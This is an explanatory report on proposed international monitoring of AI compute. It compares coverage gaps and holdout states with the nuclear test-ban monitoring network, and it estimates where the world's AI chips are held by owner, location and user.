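# Holdout States and Coverage Gaps in Proposed AI Compute Monitoring

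## What would AI compute monitoring watch, and what counts as a gap?

AI compute monitoring is a proposed kind of arms control. "Compute" means computing power and the hardware that supplies it. States that want to limit the most powerful AI systems would agree to disclose where their AI chips are and to let outsiders check what the chips are doing. These chips are specialised processors that developers use in large numbers to train and run advanced models. No such regime exists, but there are draft treaties and technical studies, most of them written since 2023. Under any of these proposals, some states may refuse to join, and some that join may hide part of their hardware. The natural precedent is the network of stations that detects nuclear test explosions, which has worked for decades with stations missing.

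### Why the proposals target chips

A modern AI model needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but compute requires chips, and the case for monitoring chips begins with their being physical objects. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from June 2025, adds that training a leading model requires a great many chips, because the computation used in such training had roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Chips in those numbers fill large buildings, and inspectors can count them. A government can also withhold chips from a buyer, which it cannot do with a published algorithm.

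Very few companies can make the chips. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, produces about 90% of the most advanced ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes similar concentration among suppliers, with three firms making the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need and a single Dutch firm, ASML, making the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A monitor could therefore see nearly every new AI chip by watching a handful of factories.

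*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Leading developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, according to the paper. This scope excludes hobbyists and most university laboratories, but it also excludes anything dangerous that can be done with few chips, a limit the paper acknowledges.

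### Units and thresholds

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on the kind of numbers that neural networks use. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and the speed of a chip is the FLOP it performs per second. Since chips differ widely in speed, analysts add up their capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision.

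A compute threshold is the amount of computation, or the size of chip cluster, above which an agreement's rules apply. The two measures are related because total computation is speed multiplied by time. Sixteen H100s working at 8-bit precision, which roughly doubles their speed, would together perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second if they reached half their theoretical speed. They would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. On the same assumptions, ten thousand H100s would reach 10^24 in a little over a day. So a state that wants to rule out large training runs can largely do so by making sure that nobody holds a large cluster unobserved.

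### One proposal in full

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants to halt progress toward AI far more capable than humans until researchers know how to make it safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published it in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, and a technical body would run the monitoring. The main limits are these:

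| Activity | Size | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training | Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Holding a cluster of chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration, in a declared facility open to monitors |

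These thresholds are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would have prohibited that training run. Other proposals set the ban as high as 10^27 FLOP. A run in the middle band would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the cluster limit.

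Monitoring under the draft consists of three tasks, one of which is to locate existing chips. Within 120 days of the treaty becoming legally binding, each party (a state that has joined and accepted monitoring) would find every cluster above the limit on its territory and bring it into a declared facility. It would then submit a register of the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and how they are networked, and would update it at least every 90 days. Governments can search using ordinary tools such as compulsory reporting, sales records and interviews with the technicians who build data centers, but Scher and colleagues still expect a limit as low as 16 to be hard to enforce.

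Tracking new chips looks easier because few factories make them. Monitors would follow each chip from fabrication through packaging and assembly to its installation in a declared cluster. A factory that monitors could not cover would have to stop making AI chips. Parties would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, at home or abroad, and would refuse by default to sell chips to states outside the agreement.

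The remaining task is to check how chips are used, which is a different problem because a chip's location reveals little about what it computes. The same hardware can train a new model or run a finished one for customers (inference). Inside declared clusters, the draft provides for inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and meters for power, heat and network traffic. Monitors could also re-run declared jobs to check that the declarations were accurate. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster links between chips than inference does, so slow cabling alone can rule out a large training run. If these measures don't give enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off, and monitors must keep confirming that they stay off.

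The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, because efficiency gains would let developers train increasingly capable models without crossing a fixed compute threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. They would rather limit capability itself, but they use compute as a proxy because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

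Scher and colleagues present their numbers as best guesses and write that the political will to adopt the proposed agreement does not yet exist. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals under the same three tasks and found that most of the effort has gone into supervising chips already under control. New chips and hidden chips have had less attention, but they matter most when a state does not cooperate.

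### Completeness and correctness

A state's declarations are complete if they cover every chip that the rules apply to, and correct if the declared chips do what the state says they do. The distinction comes from nuclear safeguards, the inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons.

The agency's inspectors used to work facility by facility, checking the material that a state had declared. In 1991, they uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq that this approach had missed. According to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, the agency's governing bodies responded between 1991 and 1993 by reaffirming that inspectors must also verify the absence of undeclared material. In 1995, according to a US Department of Energy timeline, the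 agency's board confirmed that comprehensive safeguards agreements should serve both purposes.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) lists three things for inspectors to detect under such an agreement: declared material missing from declared sites, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activity anywhere else in the country. The second closely resembles a secret training run on a registered AI cluster. Baker and colleagues class such a run as a failure of completeness, because the state's list of uses omits it. For questions of coverage, it fits better under correctness, because monitors already know where the chips are. Detecting the run takes a better meter or a more persistent inspector, while finding a hidden cluster requires searching the whole country.

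Completeness is the harder of the two to establish, because it means showing that something is not there. The IAEA promises only credible assurance and disclaims absolute assurance. Strength in one area does little to make up for weakness in the other because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a state planning a violation will choose the route on which it is least likely to be caught. Suppose monitors would catch 95% of violations on registered chips and 30% on hidden ones. The state would use hidden chips, so the regime's working detection rate would be about 30%. That figure is approximate, because a state could also spread small violations across several routes. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude from the engineering side that monitors who cannot find hidden facilities oversee only the compute that states choose to show them.

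### Four kinds of gap

A gap is any place where unmonitored compute can build up or do prohibited work. Unmonitored compute means AI chips outside the regime, whether they stand openly in a state that has declined monitoring or lie hidden in one that has accepted it. Gaps arise in four ways, here with invented examples:

1. A state never joins. *A country refuses to sign and builds a data center with 50,000 chips on its own soil.*
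2. A state joins but bars monitors from some sites. *A party opens its commercial data centers and keeps its army's closed.*
3. Monitors are in place but the telemetry stops. *The power meters at a registered cluster go silent for six weeks, and the operator blames a network fault.*
4. Chips or work move to a place without monitoring. *A company in a party rents chips abroad for a training run that it could not carry out at home.*

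When a state does not join, the register has no entries for that country. Other governments may still know a good deal about its chips from national technical means, a treaty term for satellites and other remote methods that need no consent. But they have no one in the country to tell them what the chips are used for.

A state can legally keep inspectors out of some sites. The draft allows lighter physical access to clusters that matter for national security, in exchange for more automated monitoring, because armies and intelligence agencies would otherwise object. Nuclear safeguards include a much larger concession of this type. The IAEA has voluntary offer agreements with the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, and under these agreements inspectors choose sites from a list that the state supplies.

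The draft's second tool for sites closed to inspectors is the challenge inspection, which requires a party to open a suspected site within 24 hours. But each inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so as written, either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on each country also running its own intelligence effort, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

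Telemetry is the data that monitored chips or sites send to the body that checks compliance. When it stops, monitors still know where the chips were, but they immediately lose assurance of correctness, since the chips might now be doing anything. They lose assurance of completeness more gradually, because the longer the telemetry is missing, the less sure anyone can be that the chips are still in the building. The draft would have unverifiable chips switched off, but somebody has to confirm that they are off, so this works only while the party keeps letting inspectors in.

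Movement across borders can leave a gap even when every declaration is true, because a company can do prohibited work through remote access. This means using chips in another country over a network, usually by renting them, which takes a contract rather than the trucks and false paperwork needed to smuggle chips. Inspectors could visit every registered cluster in the company's home country and find nothing wrong. The UN Scientific Advisory Board names rented data centers in other jurisdictions as a way around any monitoring that depends on where hardware is or where a seller shipped it.

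### Open holdouts and secret cheats

A holdout is a state that declines to join, or declines to host monitoring on its territory. An open holdout has promised nothing, which matters legally because the IAEA defines non-compliance as a state's violation of its obligations under its own safeguards agreement. It defines an undeclared facility as one that the state had a duty to report. If the same definitions applied to AI, a training run of 10^25 FLOP in a state that never signed would breach no agreement. The identical run in a party's hidden data center would be a serious violation, even though the danger to everyone else may be the same.

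Nuclear history has examples of each. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and acquired nuclear weapons outside it. Iraq accepted safeguards and hid its programme from the inspectors. North Korea joined the treaty, left it, and built weapons, which shows that a state can move from one category to another.

With an open holdout, the other parties know that the gap exists and roughly where it is, but they lack access and any agreed right to demand it. They do have that right with a secret cheat, but may not know that there is anything to look for. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own draft's methods for detecting covert violations do nothing to prevent overt ones. For those, the parties would have to fall back on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, more forceful disruption.

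A state that openly refuses to join could still hide its chips. Parties to the draft would promise not to hide facilities from one another's satellites or interfere with other remote observation. A holdout would have made no such promise and could camouflage any of its facilities.

Remote access can combine the two cases. The draft makes each party responsible for training runs by any company within its jurisdiction, and Scher and colleagues consider arrangements in which a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. If the third country is a holdout, its government breaks no commitment by hosting the chips, but the company's own state may be breaking one, and inspectors have no right to enter the building where the evidence is.

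## How has test-ban monitoring worked with missing stations, and does that carry over to AI?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in September 1996 and has still not entered into force, but its monitoring network is nearly finished and sends data around the clock. The network has worked well even though some states refused to join, some stations were never built and others stopped transmitting. This success is mostly due to the physics of explosions. The physics of a training run is different, so only part of this record is useful for AI.

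### The treaty and its network

The treaty will enter into force, and so bind its members, 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. Each of the 44 took part in the 1996 negotiations and appeared on the IAEA's lists of states with nuclear power or research reactors, according to the *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) from the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna.

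The test-ban treaty cannot bind any state until nine more required states ratify it. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Support elsewhere is close to universal, and CTBTO (2026) counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications in total.

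The signatories have built most of the network anyway. In November 1996 they created a Preparatory Commission, whose staff started work in March 1997, and the commission has been installing stations and running them provisionally ever since. The plan calls for 321 stations and 16 laboratories across 89 countries. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 stations and 14 laboratories, 91% of the planned facilities, as certified at the end of 2025, meaning that they had met the commission's technical and performance requirements. Of the other 28 stations, eight were built but uncertified, two were under construction, five were in contract talks and 13 had not been started.

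| Network | What it picks up | Stations planned | Certified, end of 2025 | Data availability, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Waves through the ground | 50 | 45 | 88% |
| Auxiliary seismic | The same, as a supplement | 120 | 110 | 84% |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 | 85% |
| Infrasound | Very low sound in the air | 60 | 54 | 98% |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles in the air | 80 | 73 | 96% |

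One more station has joined since. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* reports that an infrasound station at Palmer Station in Antarctica was certified on 5 October 2026. The university's engineers gave it batteries and solar panels because the network requires every station to be online at least 98% of the time.

The seismic and ocean networks' averages in the table fall well short of that requirement, mostly for routine reasons. Equipment wears out, customs offices delay spare parts, and an undersea cable at Diego Garcia has needed repair. During 2025 the CTBTO gave maintenance or technical support to more than 130 stations. The treaty also requires host countries to pay for running auxiliary seismic stations, which some developing countries struggle to do. Two Indonesian stations resumed operating only in 2025, during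 a repair effort supported by foreign donors.

### The stations that India never hosted

India had called for a halt to nuclear testing as early as 1954, but it turned against the treaty during the final negotiations, objecting that the text would let the existing nuclear powers keep their arsenals. By late June 1996 it had announced that it would not join and had withdrawn its stations from the planned network. A new draft on 28 June still made India's ratification a condition for entry into force. India then blocked the draft, so the treaty's supporters took it to the United Nations. Pakistan voted in favour there but later refused to join unless India did, according to CTBTO's *Ten years India and Pakistan conducted nuclear tests*.

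The withdrawal left gaps in the treaty's station lists. The lists in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022) are alphabetical by country, and where India would appear, three entries (a primary seismic station, an auxiliary seismic station and a radionuclide station) give no country or coordinates, only the words "to be determined". Nobody can build a station without a location, so these three are presumably among the 13 that had not been started by the end of 2025.

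The radionuclide station is probably the most serious loss. Seismic waves show that something exploded, but only radioactive particles or gases can confirm that the explosion was nuclear. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, made this point in The Hindu's *India and the CTBT* (2015), where he called the station still sought for India "vital" to finishing the network but described the network as already highly effective. These claims are compatible because a missing station makes detection slower or less sensitive in one region without disabling the whole system.

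India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, when the monitoring network was at an early stage. Seismic stations in surrounding countries picked up the largest explosions, but the US Geological Survey found only one Indian explosion on 11 May and none on 13 May, according to Physics World's *Fallout from nuclear tests continues* (1998). India had announced tests on both days, and the world learned of the 13 May tests from that announcement. Stations outside a country can therefore miss a small explosion inside it.

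### The stations that Russia stopped

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear company. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that researchers at the Middlebury Institute concluded Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The accident was not a nuclear test, so the test-ban treaty did not cover it. Still, the CTBTO announced within two days that four of its stations had registered an event coinciding with the blast, according to *4 Russian Nuclear Monitors 'Went Silent' Following Rocket Explosion* (The Moscow Times, 2019).

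Some radionuclide stations inside Russia then stopped sending data. Webb reports that only two of Russia's seven operational stations were sending data by 13 August, and that two more had resumed by 20 August. Counts of the stations that stopped differ slightly. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) lists four, first Kirov and Dubna and then two in Siberia, while Bushuev and Lasica (2019), in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*, report five. The Defence Ministry ran both the stations and the missile test. Russian officials blamed network problems, but outside experts doubted that explanation.

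The outage cut off data that could have shown which isotopes had escaped, though it did not hide the explosion itself. Knowing the isotopes would have helped other governments work out what kind of weapon Russia was building. Monitors would be in a similar position if the meters at a registered AI cluster stopped working.

Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said at the time that sending data was "strictly voluntary for any country". The treaty was not in force, so its obligations did not yet bind Russia. The network's legal basis is weak elsewhere too. Only 50 of the 89 host states have signed an agreement or arrangement with the commission governing the stations on their soil, and 42 of these are in force.

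Cooperation has nevertheless survived more serious political setbacks than a week or two of silence. Two years after Russia revoked its ratification, the CTBTO was training Russian station operators in Dubna and replacing equipment at stations in Norilsk, Peleduy and Bilibino. China, which has never ratified the treaty, had an infrasound station certified the same year. Governments seem much more willing to host monitoring stations than to ratify the treaty.

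### Why missing stations did little harm

North Korea is the clearest case of a holdout monitored from outside. It has never signed the treaty, which lists no seismic station there but places primary seismic stations around it, in South Korea, Japan, China and the Russian Far East. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017, according to CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*. Each time, the signatories received the event's location, depth, magnitude and time within hours.

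They could do this because an underground explosion squeezes the surrounding rock in all directions at once, and the resulting waves travel through the Earth without regard to borders. A seismologist who wants to locate the source has four unknowns: latitude, longitude, depth and the moment of the explosion. Each station that records the first wave supplies one equation,

arrival time = time of explosion + travel time,

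where the travel time depends on the station's distance from the source and on the depth. Four stations are enough in principle. Every station beyond the fourth improves the estimate and serves as a spare.

A hypothetical example shows how much spare stations help. Suppose ten stations are within range of a test site, each works 88% of the time, and faults occur independently. The chance that fewer than four are working at any given moment is about 3 in 100,000. If five of the ten are in the country planning the test and its government switches them all off, that chance rises to about 11%. Ordinary breakdowns hardly matter to such a network, but a deliberate shutdown does because it disables many stations at once. Spare stations are therefore most useful outside the country being monitored.

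National networks also monitor for nuclear tests. An American government agency made the finding about India's 1998 tests. The CTBTO gives member states software for combining its data with readings from local and regional stations and other global networks. A government trying to hide a test could therefore be detected by far more instruments than the 321 in the treaty.

Detecting every declared test proves little about undeclared ones, and monitoring can miss small explosions, as it did with India's on 13 May 1998. The treaty bans tests of any size, including those too small for its sensors to detect. Members can request an on-site inspection to resolve doubtful cases, but only after the treaty enters into force. President Donald Trump has accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny, and no state can use the treaty to send inspectors to check.

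### How a training run differs from an explosion

A large training run can use as much energy as a very small nuclear test, but it releases that energy far more slowly. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs that reach 10^24 FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s about 28 hours. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the run consumes about 1.4 trillion joules, equivalent to roughly a third of a kiloton of TNT. A bomb releases that energy in about a millionth of a second and shakes the ground across a continent. The data center gives it off as warm air and water over the whole run, and no instrument a few kilometres away would register anything unusual.

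A data center gives off other signs, such as heat on its roof, new power lines and heavy traffic on its cables. Satellites can pick up some of these at large sites. But a satellite has to be pointed at the right place, while a seismic station receives waves from anywhere within range. Training and inference also look much the same from above. Seismologists have a similar problem telling explosions from earthquakes, but they can compare new signals with decades of recordings and use radioactive particles to confirm that an explosion was nuclear.

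Compute monitors in one country cannot stand in for missing monitors in another, because a cluster sends no useful signal across the border. Test-ban stations can partly cover for each other. A seismic station in Japan helps to cover North Korea, and losing one station slightly reduces sensitivity over a wide area. But a power meter on a Japanese cluster gives no information about clusters in other countries, so when a state refuses compute monitors, the regime loses its whole view of what that state's chips are doing.

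Interruptions also matter more for the same reason. Suppose the meter on a cluster of 10,000 H100s sends data 88% of the time, as the average primary seismic station does. It would send nothing for 44 days a year, and no other meter would cover the gap. In that time the cluster could perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly forty times the draft's limit. A meter that stores its readings and sends them later would fill most accidental gaps, but it would not help if the operator had tampered with it.

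Once seismologists have located an underground nuclear test, there is rarely much doubt about which government was responsible. But AI chips can be moved by truck or aircraft, and developers can use them remotely from another country. Even a monitor who caught a prohibited run in progress might therefore identify only the chips' host, not the developer.

An underground nuclear test also leaves more physical evidence than a training run. Inspectors can drill into the cavity left by the explosion, and radioactive gases may later seep out and drift past distant stations. A training run produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which its owner can copy elsewhere in hours, and the chips go back to ordinary use. If nobody recorded the run while it was happening, later inspectors would depend on logs that the operator might have deleted or forged.

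AI monitoring has some advantages over test-ban monitoring. Each sensor gets only one chance to detect an explosion, while the runs that most concern Baker and colleagues occupy thousands of chips for months, which leaves time to notice a suspicious site, ask questions and look again. This advantage shrinks as the compute threshold falls or the cluster grows, as the one-day run above shows. The supply chain offers a more dependable advantage. The test-ban network cannot measure how much plutonium a country holds, but monitors at the few factories that make AI chips could, without entering a holdout country, estimate how many it has bought. The largest data centers also take a long time to build and are hard to conceal during construction. Compute monitors might therefore know more than the CTBTO about a holdout's equipment, though they would know less about its activities.

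### What a compute regime could borrow

The easiest lesson to apply to AI is to start monitoring before the treaty takes effect. If the signatories had waited for all 44 ratifications, no network would have existed to detect North Korea's tests. Instead, they spent about $3.1 billion between 1997 and 2025, around 80% of it on verification. States interested in an AI agreement could likewise begin with chip registers, factory records and trial meters at a few data centers whose operators agree, and see what fails.

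Starting early would help less with AI, though. The test-ban sensors that already operate provisionally are passive and often far from anything secret. Inspections, which are intrusive, cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. Compute monitoring needs intrusive measures from the beginning, because what a chip is computing is visible only from close up. A provisional regime could probably count chips fairly well but check their use only where the owners agreed.

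The overlapping coverage in test-ban monitoring is worth copying for AI, but neighbouring countries cannot provide it. It has to come from several independent measurements of the same site: electricity, heat, network traffic, re-run jobs, and the chip buyer's purchase records. In the Nyonoksa case, Russia's stations failed together because one ministry controlled them, and five meters that share a host's power supply and network cable would fail together too. At least some of the evidence should therefore come from sources outside the host's control, such as a foreign factory's sales ledger or another state's satellite.

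Over a period of decades, political interruptions, broken parts and unpaid bills are all close to certain. An agreement can settle in advance who pays for the meters, how spare parts get through customs, and what must happen when data stops. Before entry into force, the test ban has no binding rule for what happens when data stops, which left Ryabkov free to call the whole arrangement voluntary. The switch-off rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues is a much harsher default than anything in the test-ban system, but a regime without overlapping stations needs it more.

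The CTBTO's network is 91% complete, which is reassuring for test-ban monitoring, but none of that reassurance carries over to AI compute. Waves from a test in India still reach stations in Kazakhstan and Thailand, so the missing 9% of facilities does not leave a comparable share of the Earth unmonitored. A compute regime that monitored 91% of the world's AI chips could not directly observe what the other 9% were doing, and the danger would depend heavily on whether those chips were in one country or spread across fifty.

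## Where are the world's AI chips, and whose refusal would matter most?

American companies own most of the world's AI chips and keep most of them in the United States. China has roughly a tenth, and large clusters are growing in Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Most of the chips are made in Taiwan, and much of their memory comes from South Korea. A state can therefore matter to a compute-monitoring regime because it hosts chips, is home to their owners and users, or makes them, and its refusal would cause different problems in each case.

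### Counting chips and their owners

The most detailed public counts come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. Koopmanschap and Barten used its data to put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but that number matches Epoch's total in H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. H100-equivalents measure computing power, so an inspector checking serial numbers would get a different count. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to satisfy US export rules. Those chips amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents, while one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips counts as about 2.5.

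Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the stock of AI chips from sales by the five largest chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei). For Nvidia, it relies mainly on reported revenue and chip prices, and checks the result against the company's statements about shipments. It converts the totals to H100-equivalents using peak speeds at 8-bit precision. The upper end of a typical estimate's range is about twice the lower end. The count omits smaller designers and does not subtract chips that have worn out, though few chips probably have, because most of the stock is new.

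Assigning the chips to owners takes more guesswork, because Nvidia does not publish a list of its customers. It has told investors that its four or five largest buyers account for about half of its data-center revenue. According to its *Methodology* for the ownership data, Epoch AI divided that half among named companies using analysts' estimates, which gave Microsoft about 21% of the revenue in 2025 and Meta about 13%. It then checked whether each company had spent enough on buildings and equipment to make its share plausible.

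The results are useful but uncertain. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an April 2026 correction that removed about a million H100-equivalents from the world total because the researchers had not subtracted Oracle's chips from a residual category. That error was nearly as large as the stock that Epoch attributes to China's legal purchases and domestic production.

Errors of this size would not change the overall pattern. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Adding SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and the cloud company CoreWeave brings the total to about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, the amount that Koopmanschap and Barten describe as traced to an owner. All seven companies are American. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch assigns 1.12 million to Chinese companies and 3.36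 million to everyone else, including dozens of smaller cloud providers, national AI projects, and unidentified buyers.

### Finding the buildings

Locating chips is harder than counting sales. Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch AI had located about 15% of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-center database has since put coverage at 46% of the world's deployed AI capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%.

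The researchers find candidate sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, and then look for building permits. They often estimate a site's size by counting its cooling equipment. At Google's data center in Omaha, they identified seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit. They use cooling capacity to estimate electrical power, and then estimate the number of chips from that. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 and the equipment around it draw about 1.5 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts of computing equipment would mean about 68,000 H100s. The researchers often have to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time, so a site is also harder to size when its owner is unknown.

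Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch's database, lists 13.9 million H100-equivalents at tracked sites in early September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts coverage that month at 44%, which implies about 32 million worldwide, up by more than half since the end of 2025. This total is very approximate because the coverage figure is uncertain, but continued shipments at the late-2025 rate would have produced a similar number.

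No public source breaks down the world's entire stock of AI chips by country. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites Epoch estimates that give the United States about 70% and China about 15%. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* maps 482 clusters with known locations and puts the two countries' shares at 77.6% and 10.8%. Both splits depend on which sites researchers find, and they find few in China. Only three of the 86 sites in Epoch's September database were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources, not to a lack of Chinese construction.

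The five largest known AI data centers are all in the United States. Epoch AI's *Data centers*, which covers 99 sites, ranks SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis first, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The top five, in Tennessee, Texas, Indiana, Ohio and Georgia, together hold 4.9 million, so monitoring them could cover perhaps a seventh of the world's AI compute.

### When owner, location and user differ

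Oracle, an American company, has a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that serves ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Such chips count toward the United States' total when chips are counted by owner, Malaysia's when they are counted by location, and China's when they are counted by user. All three counts would be correct, but adding them together would count the same chips three times.

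Malaysia could let inspectors into the building, the United States could require Oracle to hand over customer records, and China could require ByteDance to declare what it had trained. If Malaysia alone refused, inspectors would lose physical access but might still learn a good deal from the American owner.

AI developers commonly use chips that other companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic 1.2 million. Both owned at most a small part of this hardware and rented from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's main AI laboratory and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 30% of the world's stock. All five developers belong to American companies, so the United States would have strong control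 over the largest training runs even if they all took place abroad.

### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It reaches this total by adding four sources of supply:

| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
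|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad that Chinese companies rent | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but works from demand. It estimates the compute needed to serve China's AI users and adds a training cluster of about 128,000 H100-equivalents, which gives a minimum of about 558,000. It then assumes that this minimum is 20% of China's total, because many chips are in reserve, in transit or between jobs.

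The two authors compared results only after finishing, so copying doesn't explain the match. But the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the demand estimate depends heavily on the assumed 20%. Assuming 10% would have given 5.6 million, and assuming 40% would have given 1.4 million. ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is within a factor of ten of the truth.

About 1.8 million of these chips are inside China, and that number matters more for a monitoring regime. If China refused to take part, inspectors could not reach those chips, while the other million are in countries that might admit inspectors. Epoch's data give nearly the same total, 1.78 million: 1.12 million from legal purchases and domestic production, plus 660,000 smuggled chips, the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The two totals agree partly because ChinaTalk took its Nvidia and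 Huawei sales figures from Epoch. Tao reports an official Chinese figure of 788 exaFLOPS at 16-bit precision for June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s. That is lower than either estimate, but it describes the stock six months earlier.

On these figures, China held about 9% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts its share at about 11% when measured by electricity use, even though the Epoch ownership data it relies on leave out smuggled chips. The share is higher by this measure because Chinese chips and the slowed-down Nvidia models do less work per watt. For example, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts in November 2026 at Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, while a site in Malaysia has seven times the compute on less than three times the power.

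### Malaysia, the Gulf and other hosts

That Malaysian site is DayOne Nusajaya in Johor, just across the border from Singapore. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that it had 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 584,000 in October 2026, about a third of what all of China had at the end of 2025. Epoch could not establish who owns the chips. Chinese companies including ByteDance and Tencent operate in Johor, as do Microsoft and Oracle, according to Nikkei's *Malaysia's data center boom*, so the site's location is weak evidence of who owns them.

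The United Arab Emirates is at an earlier stage. Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) describes a planned five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, a state-backed Emirati company, is building the first gigawatt with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed no working capacity on 23 November 2026, but projected 253,000 H100-equivalents in December and two million by early 2028. G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them. The Emirati government would then have influence over the chips' owner as well as the building, whereas Malaysia lacks such influence over Oracle, whose cluster it hosts.

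Elsewhere, the known sites are smaller and the plans are much larger:

| Country | What exists or is planned | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | CoreWeave site, 51,000 H100-equivalents | Operating since July 2025 |
| Australia | Firmus site in Melbourne, 46,000 H100-equivalents | Operating since about August 2026 |
| India | 5 GW in three projects | Announced |
| South Korea | 4 GW in two projects | Announced |
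| Canada | 3.6 GW in two projects | Announced |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW in three projects | Announced |
| Brazil | 2.5 GW in two projects | Announced |
| Japan | Sites of several hundred megawatts | Planned |

The two operating sites come from Globaia's copy of the Epoch data, and the plans come from Europe 2031. Announcements do not reliably show how many chips are installed, and Europe 2031 forecasts that projects of several gigawatts will face more risk in these countries than in the United States or Europe. It still projects that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will hold around 11% of the world's compute by the end of the decade, more than it projects for Europe.

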